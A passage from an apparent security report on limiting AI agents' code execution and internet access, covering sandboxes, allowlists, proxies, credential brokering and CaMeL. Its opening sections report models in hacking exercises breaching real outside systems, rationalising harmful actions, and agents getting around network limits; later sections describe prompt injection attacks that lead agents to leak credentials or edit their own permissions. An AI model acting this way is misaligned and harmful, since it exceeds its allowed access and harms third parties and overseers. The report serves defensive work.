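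The harm was far smaller than at Hugging Face. AISI's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), states that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. Their network access was barely restricted, so this was not a case of a network limit failing.

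### Test failures or reckless models?

In July, Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. There are good reasons for this view. In the exercises, the models were told to attack something, were not told which systems were out of bounds, and were given false information about the internet. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It has since found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three breaches.

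OpenAI has similar evidence. After the July attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and runtime, instead of the bare test set-up, could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The attack is therefore a very poor guide to how often ChatGPT breaks into companies.

But in September Anthropic withdrew much of its earlier explanation, writing that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. It now identified two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

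The best evidence comes from the Mythos 5 run. The model kept describing the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. Anthropic's researchers showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh sessions of the same model. Those sessions judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs only three times, or about 1% of the time.

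The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. Shortly before the model committed to uploading the package, they added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful path stayed at around 45%. The model stopped in most reruns only when a line of text stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

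Reminders of the rules quickly lost their effect. When the researchers inserted a message limiting the task to named systems, the model stopped 90% of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed the message. This is a good reason not to count a written instruction as a network limit.

These results are hard to explain as an innocent misunderstanding. However, Anthropic was studying its own product and used AI models to classify most of the outputs, and METR's independent review is still to come. The results also vary by model. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. In a simulated version of the package exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also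 thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

In the AISI runs, Mythos 5 targeted real people even though nobody had left a connection open by accident or told the agents that the internet was unavailable. These runs are therefore harder to dismiss as a test failure, although the filters were off there too.

Training is a plausible source of the recklessness. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answers online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's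 public models. The experiment shows that reward hacking can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the Mythos 5 breach, for which Anthropic could find no single root cause.

Both explanations are partly right. Claude reached strangers' computers because of the misconfiguration, and recklessness explains much of what it did to them. Both give anyone setting a limit a reason to have the network settings checked, because operators make mistakes with them and the model's own restraint is a poor substitute for correct settings.

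### No comparison without code

These incidents don't allow a comparison between agents that can run code and agents that can't, because every agent involved could run code. Hacking exercises are nearly impossible without it. OpenAI's standard setup gave agents tools for typing commands, running Python, browsing the web and installing packages, and controlled network access separately.

A strict code limit would probably have prevented most of the harm, since the agents needed programs to find and exploit flaws. It might not have prevented the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could post there with only the minimal permissions it needed to install packages, and a fixed tool for installing packages might have allowed this too. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction doesn't settle the question either, because that test changed the model's instructions and surrounding software,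 and the exercise was still a hacking task.

A proper comparison would give the same model the same impossible tasks with and without an interpreter, using tasks that an agent can attempt without programming. Until someone does this, the case for limiting code execution rests on reasoning about what programs can do, with the incidents as illustrations.

The evidence for network limits is better, though partly for the trivial reason that an agent cannot break into outside systems it cannot reach. Anthropic believes its breaches would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In the Hugging Face attack, however, the agents got around OpenAI's network limit through the one service the company had left open for a sensible purpose.

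The incidents are also a poor guide to how often an agent will overreach. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's July review found breaches in six of about 141,000. The set-ups were too different to infer much from either figure about an office assistant working on a spreadsheet.

### Would an AI improve itself?

The 2026 incidents concern what existing models do with code. Tegmark's reason for not teaching AI to code was the risk of an intelligence explosion. Many people close to the work take this seriously. The writer of The Attack Surface, a newsletter, interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, and 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The danger they describe is that AI systems would improve much faster than people's ability to oversee them. (This is a small set of interviews,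 and it says little about how common the view is across the field.)

The classic version of the worry assumes that a capable system would choose to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that most such systems would have good reason not to. He accepts the usual argument that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would threaten the people who made it, and points out that it would pose the same threat to an AI that made it.

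Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable successor and tells it to collect steel. The successor may start by dismantling the original's hardware. Giving the successor the same goal may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the original has built a stronger competitor.

Even if both systems were trained towards the same score, their goals could differ, because training often instils a goal that only correlates with a high score. The original might have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, while its successor might discover that casting them is quicker and learn to value that instead. From the original's point of view, the successor would be a failure that it should not have built.

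Whether a system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its maker intends. Salib argues that recognising the danger is the easiest. Most people can follow the argument, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems develop in the same order, one that can improve itself will already understand why it shouldn't. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, if the systems have any influence over it.

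The argument exposes an assumption that the classic story rarely defends, but it applies only to systems that pursue their own goals and decide for themselves whether to improve. Salib excludes AI tools that people use to improve AI, and calls them "a serious danger". A company can order an agent to write better training software whether or not the agent wants to improve itself. The researchers in the interviews were worried about this kind of automation.

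The events of July 2026 also count somewhat against two of Salib's premises. He assumes that a system that recognises a danger will act on it. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then found reasons to publish it, and did. That danger was to other people, though, and a system might be more careful about a threat to its own goals. Salib also expects copies of a system to be rivals, because each is likely to care about its own results. But the agents at OpenAI shared their discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

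Salib's paper was also early. He posted the first version in May 2023, and the 2024 version still uses GPT-4 as its example of what AI can do.

Salib wants regulators to concentrate on other dangers, including hacking and deception, for which limits on code and network access are more obviously useful. He also suggests that AI systems might protect themselves by sabotaging human research into stronger AI, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code, but that is a weak reason to let them run code.

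Preventing self-improvement would require a different rule from preventing break-ins. A network limit might have protected Hugging Face, but an agent that helps to train the next model inside its own company does not need to reach outside systems. A ban on executing code would slow that work, but an employee could still run the training program that the agent wrote. A rule to prevent self-improvement would have to restrict what AI systems may contribute to developing their successors.

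## Restricting the code an agent may write and run

A developer can limit an AI system's use of code anywhere from the strictest setting, where a model only produces text, to the loosest, where an agent rewrites its own tools.

| Setting | What enforces it | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The runtime offers no tools | Direct action by the system | A person or another program runs the code it wrote |
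| Fixed tools with checked arguments | The tools' own code and the runtime's checks | Operations that no developer prepared | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| A small restricted language | The language's interpreter, plus analysis of each program | Operations that the language lacks | Harmful combinations of permitted operations |
| Any program in a disposable sandbox without network access | The operating system or a virtual machine | Lasting damage and contact with outsiders | Wrong results, escape through a flaw, harmful files that somebody takes out |
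| Any program with lasting storage | The same, plus rules on which folders persist | Changes outside those folders | Planted files that affect later sessions |
| Permission to change its own tools | Only controls that the agent cannot edit | Whatever those controls cover | New tools, weaker safeguards |

The order reflects how freely the system can program, not how much harm it can do. A system that has only a fixed tool for paying suppliers could lose more money than one that can run any program in a sealed sandbox.

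### How each setting works

A text-only system can still cause trouble if the software that displays its output also executes commands contained in it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on command-line tools that printed a model's output straight to the user's terminal. Hidden instructions led the model to produce control codes, which the terminal executed, for example to change the clipboard. Developers who want a system to produce only text need to remove such codes before displaying its output.

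When an agent is limited to fixed tools, the runtime has to control both the list of tools and their arguments. Pirch and colleagues recommend preventing any changes to the list while the agent runs, recording where each tool came from, and checking every argument. Otherwise a malicious skill can replace a trusted tool with its own version, which the agent will keep calling by the old name. The researchers also tried to insert extra commands into tool calls and succeeded on three of their four agents.

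A restricted language lets the model combine tools in ways nobody prepared in advance. In the research designs CaMeL and FIDES, the agent writes a program for the task, and other software can analyse where that program would send each piece of data. For the Paris errand, the program might fetch a forecast and write seven rows to a spreadsheet. If it also passed the user's street address to the weather service, the analysis could detect this. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the approach assumes tools with a clear meaning. Software can analyse a command such as "write a row", but not one such as "click here on the screen".

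*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes Cloudflare's Code Mode, which is a step closer to allowing unrestricted code. The model writes a program that runs inside a sandbox and can call the tools as functions.

The chat service claude.ai lets the model run any program in a disposable container. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the container's files last for one session and the model cannot reach the user's files. The company describes both the potential damage and the most Claude can do there as minimal.

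Developers should check that a disposable sandbox leaves no data behind. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two commercial agent products that their team at IBM Research attacked with permission. In one product, data survived from one container to the next, so a user might have read files left by someone else.

An agent with lasting storage can also affect what happens after its session ends. It can write a harmful program into a project folder, and a developer may later run that program outside the sandbox. Even a settings file can act as code. For example, Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code that let a downloaded project's settings file run commands before the user agreed to trust the folder.

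An agent that can change its own tools can remove the limits on itself. Researchers used prompt injection to make Amp, a coding agent, edit its own settings file, for example by adding malicious commands to the list of commands it could run without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing agents from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any edit. NVIDIA's NemoClaw similarly runs OpenClaw in a container that stops OpenClaw from reconfiguring itself.

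### Bans in the model

A developer could instead train the model to refuse to run code, or remove code from its training data. Either measure changes what the model is likely to write, but the runtime would still run any code it wrote.

Refusals are less reliable against an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic reports that in one prompt injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

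A model may also fail to recognise that a request is harmful. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine set-up task, but one step instructed Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a filter that checks for departures from the user's wishes would have found none. A sandbox that hid the credentials file would have prevented the theft even if Claude had followed the instructions.

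An agent may also run code that it recognises as dangerous. Eykholt and colleagues asked an agent for code that would give them remote control of the computer the agent ran on. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

Removing code from the training data would make the model a worse programmer, but a model with an interpreter needs little skill to do damage. The command to delete a folder is a few characters long, and an attacker can put a finished program on a web page for the model to copy.

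A ban trained into a model has one advantage over a limit in the runtime, because people who download the model get the ban with it. But they may be able to undo the ban by training the model further.

### Tools that are really interpreters

A ban on code tools in the runtime works only if the developer knows which tools run code, and some do so without appearing to. Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes an MCP tool that takes a chart specification and passes it to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Anyone who controls the specification can therefore run a program. The researchers' automatic scan flagged 377 servers in one public registry as vulnerable. They checked 41 by hand and confirmed 37.

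Database queries are programs too. They are usually written in SQL, which can delete records as well as read them. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that make a model generate SQL for actions it should not carry out. A spreadsheet formula is also a small program, and in some applications it can fetch data from a web address. The formula may not run until someone opens the file on another computer, outside the agent's sandbox.

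Lists of approved commands have the same weakness. One product that Eykholt and colleagues tested had a terminal tool limited to commands its developers considered safe. The developers had left out the command for deleting files and blocked certain options on other commands, but some of the remaining commands, meant for finding and editing files, had little-known features that could run any other command.

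Users make this mistake in their own settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much.

To find hidden interpreters, a developer has to trace each argument through the tool's code to where it ends up. If a database, a shell, a formula engine or a function like `eval` treats the argument as instructions, the tool belongs with the code tools, whatever its name. Looking only for terminals is not enough. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorted a collection of MCP tools by function and classed only 5.0% as terminal execution, compared with 7.1% as database access and 22.4% as content processing. The researchers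 warn that many kinds of tool may pass a user's input to a sensitive operation.

The developer can often close the gap by narrowing the argument a tool accepts. A tool that inserts a supplier number and a month into a prewritten query does not need to accept SQL from the model. The inventory should also record who runs each tool, because the owner of a remote tool can change what it does after the developer has approved it.

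### Building a sandbox

If the agent needs to run its own programs, the sandbox limits what they can do. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Most sandboxes block some of these calls.

The program should run under an account without administrator rights, so that it cannot change the system's settings. It should have access only to the folders required for its task. This matters most on a developer's computer, where passwords and private keys may be a few folders away from the project. A system-call filter blocks requests to the operating system that the task doesn't require, and quotas stop a faulty program from taking all the memory or starting thousands of copies of itself.

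All of these restrictions must also cover child processes, which is easy to get wrong. Pirch and colleagues had to extend their own monitoring software because it watched a single process and could miss its child processes. Programs launched through Docker, a popular system for running containers, were also a problem because they appeared under a different parent process.

Putting an agent in a container does not guarantee these protections. In one product, Eykholt and colleagues found a container that barely filtered system calls, did not restrict outbound connections, and had certificates and internal addresses left inside it.

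The sandbox also has to contain every tool the agent can use. Claude Code's sandboxed Bash tool covers Bash commands, but Anthropic warns that the built-in file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine isolates them too.

Pirch and colleagues tried five attacks that a good sandbox should block, such as harvesting credentials and changing the agent's configuration. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four. Nanobot blocked all five, but only because the researchers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default.

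### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for the short commands that coding agents run, sometimes dozens of times a minute. The sandbox needs no administrator rights and divides the work between the kernel and a supervisor program that runs outside the sandbox.

The kernel enforces every rule that Sandlock can settle before the program starts, such as which folders the program may read and which system calls are off limits. The supervisor decides requests that depend on details known only while the program is running, such as the destination of a connection. A hostile program might show the supervisor a permitted address and swap in another before the kernel reads it. Sandlock prevents this by copying the address once, checking the copy and making the connection itself. Sandlock refuses any request it cannot check safely.

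The supervisor also limits memory, processor time and the number of processes. Wang and Zheng consider these quotas good enough for a program that uses too much by accident, but they recommend Linux's built-in control groups for one written to exhaust the machine's resources.

Sandlock can also hold back a program's changes to files until the user accepts or discards them. If the agent deleted the wrong folder of spreadsheets, the user could look at the deletions before they took effect.

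Sandlock's measured overhead is small. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. Redis, a database program, handled about 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the noise. In Docker, it ran at about 76% of its normal rate. Sandlock was slower when the supervisor had to handle each network message, which raised a short round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. This delay hardly matters to an agent whose calls to a model take at least a tenth of a second.

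The developers obtained these preliminary results on one computer. Sandlock also passed all ten of their checks of whether it allowed and refused the right things. The checks show that the rules work as written, but nobody was trying to break out. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not protect against flaws in the kernel itself, and they recommend a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine, for hostile programs on shared computers. This exclusion matters more after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got out by finding unknown flaws in the software around them.

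Any sandbox also needs upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

### Asking a person first

An alternative is to let the agent write any program but have a person approve each one before it runs. Claude Code started this way, asking before it changed files, ran most commands or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and 97% in a later count.

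Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

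The testers were working in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files. The company was also promoting its own product, auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action instead of a person. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did. But it let through 116 of the 1,053, so auto mode cannot replace a sandbox.

Approval also has a problem when the person and the model see different things. One of the products that Eykholt and colleagues attacked worked on GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that programmers post about a project. Its developers argued that anyone who assigned an issue to the agent had consented to whatever the agent then did. But an attacker could put instructions in an issue that the model would receive but the page would not show, so the person would be approving something they had never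 seen.

People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks less often and about something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Approval is most useful for a few important decisions, such as whether to change live data, with a sandbox handling the rest.

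Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84% in the company's internal use. Claude can run commands inside the sandbox without asking for permission, and it asks when it needs access to something outside. The figure doesn't measure harm. Fewer requests improve safety only if the sandbox confines what Claude runs and people read the remaining requests.

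### An invoice agent with five tools

Suppose a company has an agent that compares suppliers' invoices with its purchase orders. The agent writes and runs Python on a computer that also holds the accounts ledger and the payroll. The company decides to remove Python and provide five fixed tools:

- `list_invoices` takes a supplier number and a month, and returns the number, date and amount of each invoice.
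- `read_invoice` takes an invoice number and returns the main details.
- `read_order` does the same for a purchase order.
- `compare_amounts` takes one invoice and one order, and calculates the difference.
- `flag_invoice` marks an invoice for a person to check, with a reason from a fixed list.

The list of reasons is fixed because free text might end up in a spreadsheet, where an entry that begins with an equals sign can become a formula.

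| Task | Result with the five tools |
|---|---|
| Match an invoice to the order number printed on it | Survives |
| Flag an invoice that charges more than the order | Survives |
| Spot an invoice that a supplier has sent twice | Survives for a short list, but the model may miss one among hundreds |
| Read an invoice in an unfamiliar file format | Fails, because `read_invoice` handles only the formats its developer prepared |
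| Match one invoice to several orders when the order numbers are missing | Fails in all but simple cases, because it means searching through many combinations |
| Compare an invoice in euros with an order in dollars | Fails, because no tool converts currencies |
| Draw a chart of the suppliers that overcharge most often | Fails |

If a supplier hides instructions in an invoice, an agent that can run Python might follow them and copy the payroll or alter the ledger. The five tools don't allow it to do either. The supplier could still trick the agent into not flagging an inflated invoice, and the company would lose money if it paid every unflagged invoice. The company can prevent this by having ordinary software compare every invoice, flagged or not, with its order before payment.

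The right remedy for a failed task depends on how often the task comes up. If euro invoices arrive every week, it is worth writing a sixth tool to convert currencies. For an odd file format or a one-off chart, the company could let the agent run Python in a disposable sandbox that has no network access and contains only copies of the relevant invoices.

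## Restricting the internet addresses an agent may reach

The invoice agent could work without a network, but many agents can't. An agent that fixes bugs has to download the project and its libraries, and data can also get out through each of those connections.

OpenAI's guide to its coding agent, Codex, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The bug report contains a one-line script and a request to run it. The script sends the project's latest code change to an outside website.

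The safest way to restrict an agent's network access is to start with no connection and add access in small steps. The process has seven parts: block all outbound traffic, force traffic through a proxy, list the permitted domains, limit methods and content, keep credentials away from the agent, make extra access temporary, and log everything.

### One way out

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a container with no network interface, so no program inside it can open an outside connection. Refusing every connection by default blocks destinations that a list of forbidden sites would miss, such as a domain an attacker registered minutes earlier.

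The engineer then makes a single opening that leads to a proxy, a program that receives requests and forwards only those its rules allow. In Anthropic's design, the proxy runs outside the container, so a hijacked agent can send it requests but can't edit its rules. The later steps require all traffic to pass through this single point.

A weaker arrangement leaves the network on and uses an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read, to direct them to the proxy. Anthropic warns that some programs ignore the setting. The built-in `fetch` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, does so by default. If the ordinary network is still open, such a program bypasses the limit, and if the network is closed, the program fails, which somebody at least notices. Such a failure may explain a complaint in *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum,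 about tests that couldn't reach an outside service. Another user replied that `fetch` needed the proxy setting.

Like the other sandbox rules, the limit has to cover child processes. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in an environment where the agent couldn't reconfigure the proxy and every child process inherited the restrictions. The agents learned of the rules only when a command failed.

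### Domains, methods and content

The third step, the allowlist, reopens the connections the task needs. Small differences in how a product matches addresses against its list can change which sites an agent may reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in Codex's local version, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, while `**.example.com` covers both. A single `*` permits any public site that no other rule forbids.

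The domain name system (DNS) translates a domain name into a numerical address, and whoever controls the domain can also change that address. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a permitted name first leads to a harmless address and then, after the check, to a machine inside the company's own network. Codex looks up each name first and refuses it if the address is private, but OpenAI concedes that this reduces the risk without removing it. Sandlock, the sandbox by Wang and Zheng, looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps that address for the whole run. This prevents rebinding but rules out wildcards, since Sandlock can only look up specific names.

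A permitted site may have both safe and unsafe uses, so requests to it can also be limited by method and content. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent with a good reason to contact an address may also be able to reach an attacker's endpoint there. A rule that specifies the method, host and path, like the one NVIDIA uses for GitHub, can separate safe uses from unsafe ones.

Encryption makes such rules harder to apply. Most websites use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, so an ordinary proxy can check which host a program is connecting to but can't read the request's method, path or content. To read them, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and then encrypt it again. The engineer also has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs will trust it. Sandlock makes decryption optional and, without it, applies only destination rules to HTTPS traffic.

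Decryption allows much narrower rules, but it exposes to the proxy every password and private document that passes through. For a single well-understood service, a custom tool that makes the request from outside the sandbox is often simpler. Anthropic suggests this for Git, which most developers use to track changes to code. The agent sends a Git command to the tool, and a proxy on the host adds the credentials and contacts the remote server.

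### Keys, temporary access and logs

The same proxy can hold the agent's credentials, which engineers call credential brokering. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a system in which the agent's sandbox contains only a placeholder for each key. A proxy on the user's computer finds the real key and writes it into the outgoing request, so a hijacked agent can't leak the key.

The agent can still use the key for as long as the proxy keeps attaching it, so the proxy should limit what each key can do. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes how this works in Claude Code on the web, the version of its coding agent that runs on the company's servers. A dedicated proxy replaces a limited credential with the user's real GitHub credential. It accepts new code only for the branch, or working copy, that the session is using, and it allows requests to GitHub's programming interface only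 for projects attached to the session.

Brokering can also keep an agent from uploading the user's files to an attacker's account. An attacker could attempt this by putting their own key for a permitted service in the hidden instructions. Docker's proxy overwrites the key in a request to any service it manages, so the files should end up in the user's account instead.

The sixth step is to grant extra access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. In Codex's cloud version, a setup script installs the software with full internet access and any secrets the user has configured, and the system removes the access and the secrets before the agent starts. Sandlock can withdraw access during a run. Installing packages needs the network but testing the program usually doesn't, so the supervisor can cut the connection when the tests begin.

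Temporary internet access gives a hidden instruction less time to do harm, but it doesn't make the period of access safe. Packages can run their own code during installation, so a malicious package could send out the user's secrets in Codex's setup phase, before the AI model had done anything.

Extra access also tends to stay in place if someone has to remove it by hand. In Claude Code on the web, the list of allowed domains belongs to a saved environment that later sessions can reuse, so a domain that a user adds for one task stays on the list until someone deletes it.

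The last step is to log every request, including refused ones. A refusal may mean that the list of allowed addresses is too short, or it may be the first sign of a prompt injection. The proxy in Claude Code on the web records the host names that sessions look up. That record would show that an agent had contacted an unexpected site, but not what it sent.

A log is also useful only if someone reads it. GitHub's Copilot coding agent adds a warning to its pull request (the proposed change that a person reviews) whenever the firewall has blocked a connection, according to *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). This is a sensible place for the warning because the reviewer is already looking there. Codex's local version can export detailed logs, but the feature is off by default. The reader must also act on what they see. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious traffic two weeks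 before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test run continue.

### Five grades of access

An allowlist is only one of several ways to give an agent information from the internet.

| Grade | What the agent can read | How data could still leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Files already in the sandbox | Through the link to the model's provider, or in files that somebody takes out | Codex's cloud agent by default |
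| Stored copies of pages | Pages that another party collected earlier | In search terms, which go to whoever runs the store | Codex's default web search |
| Search through an intermediary | Recent pages, as extracts or summaries | In search terms | Claude Code's web search |
| Allowlist | Anything on the listed sites | Through any listed site that accepts data | Claude Code on the web by default |
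| Open web with monitoring | Almost any public page | To any site, though a log may reveal it later | The "Full" setting of Claude Code on the web |

The stored copies in Codex come from an index that OpenAI maintains. The agent never contacts the site itself, so an attacker can't read stolen data in the site's log. OpenAI adds that users should still treat the results as untrusted, since a page may have contained hidden instructions when OpenAI copied it. Stored pages also go out of date, which would make them useless for next week's forecast. (Developers can use stored pages for training and testing models as well.)

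An agent can get current information through an intermediary without connecting to the sites itself. Claude Code summarises search results before they reach the main model, which removes some hidden instructions, but a summary can still repeat them.

An allowlist works best when the user knows in advance which sites the job requires, but that isn't always possible. Anthropic's *Network requirements* covers a product that retrieves scientific papers. Free copies may be on any university's or publisher's website, so Anthropic expects some downloads to fail on a network that permits only listed hosts. Unrestricted access avoids this problem, except on sites that refuse agents, but monitoring usually detects a leak only after it has happened. Someone who finds a stolen password in the log can change it, but a leaked medical record is much harder to put right.

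The grades rank risk only roughly. An allowlist with one internal website could be safer than a search tool that sends the agent's queries to another company.

### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

OpenAI and Anthropic set different defaults for internet access in their cloud coding agents. OpenAI's Codex works offline after the setup phase unless the user turns on internet access. The user can then start from an empty list of allowed domains, permit every domain, or choose "Common dependencies", a ready-made list of 71 domains for downloading software.

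Claude Code on the web defaults to a setting called "Trusted", which permits roughly 200 domains, including GitHub, package registries and the main cloud platforms. The other settings are no access, a custom list and any domain. The default lets Claude install a missing package during a task, which Codex can't do unless its user has turned on internet access.

On a user's own computer, Codex also runs commands without network access by default, and it asks before running one that needs a connection. Its web search uses stored pages, but defaults to live pages if the user switches to full access.

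In Claude Code on the web, the "None" setting leaves some connections open. The agent must still exchange messages with Anthropic's model, and *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that this link "may allow data to exit" the virtual machine. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy under every setting. Connectors, which link Claude to other services through MCP, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so it bypasses the domain list. An inspector who read only the domain list would miss all three routes.

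Companies that use Claude Code on the web also can't impose a single list on all their staff. Administrators can share an environment with a strict list, but it appears alongside the environments employees have made for themselves.

On Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, a user can store keys outside the sandbox, and the system attaches them to matching requests. Team and Enterprise customers can't do this yet. If they put a key in an ordinary environment variable, any command that Claude runs can read it. This is odd, because businesses probably have the more valuable keys.

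Other companies offer similar choices. GitHub's Copilot agent comes with a recommended list of allowed addresses. An administrator can add to the list, remove it, or turn the firewall off. Kiro's *Internet Access* lists three levels of access for that coding agent: the connections it needs to work, common software sources, and the open internet. Companies seem to disagree about which setting a new user should get.

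### How an allowlist fails

A permitted site may let anyone post code, comments and files, as many sites that programmers use do, and an agent that can post there can publish whatever it has read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of e-mail. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, a hidden instruction can get the agent to put private data in a plausible message. The proxy would forward the message because the mail server is on the list of permitted addresses.

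An agent can upload data without using a public website. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a service meant to supply software packages. Anyone adding a site to an allowlist should therefore check what uploads it accepts as well as what it provides.

A broad list can also come close to open access. The "Trusted" list has about 200 entries, but they include every subdomain of `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, where Amazon's and Google's cloud customers store files and run services. The list therefore covers the servers of a vast number of organisations, and an attacker can become a customer too. A company that uses Amazon's storage can avoid this by listing the exact address of its own storage area.

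The third weakness is that a configuration error can remove the limit without anyone noticing. Codex's local version has separate switches for network access and for the proxy that applies the domain rules. If a user turns on the first but forgets the second, commands can contact any site, even if the user has written a list of domains. People tend to fix an overly strict list quickly because downloads fail and users complain, but a missing limit produces no error message. Anthropic did not disclose the January breach in its misconfigured tests until September.

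### Splitting the task

Some of these failures are less serious if the part of the system that reads untrusted text has no way to send anything. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the usual kind of data theft by prompt injection. Many useful jobs need all three, but perhaps not at the same time.

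Sandlock lets a developer split a job into stages, each with its own permissions, and pass the output of one stage to the next. Suppose a company wants to sort customers' e-mails and report urgent faults to a repair service. The first stage reads the e-mails and has no network access. It outputs a customer number and one of four fault codes. The second stage can contact the repair service but never receives the e-mails. An instruction hidden in an e-mail could still make the first stage choose the wrong code, but it couldn't make that stage send the customer list to a stranger.

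The protection depends on how tightly the first stage is restricted in what it can pass to the second. If the first stage writes a free-text summary, it may copy the attacker's instruction into it, and the second stage will then read untrusted text while connected to a network.

A more flexible option is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), the restricted-language design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this design, CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, but it never reads untrusted material. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from that material. An interpreter carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.

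Suppose a user asks the system to send a sales report to the client whose address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write a plan like this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("client's e-mail address", notes)
report = read_file("sales report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

If an attacker alters the notes to include an instruction to delete all the files, nothing happens, because the model that reads the notes can't delete anything and the plan is already fixed. But if the attacker replaces the client's address with one of their own, separating the two models doesn't help, because the plan still runs as written and sends the report to the attacker.

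CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it. In this example, the address is tagged as coming from the notes, and the report is tagged as readable only by staff and existing clients. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". The attacker's address doesn't belong to a permitted reader, so the policy returns "deny" and the report isn't sent.

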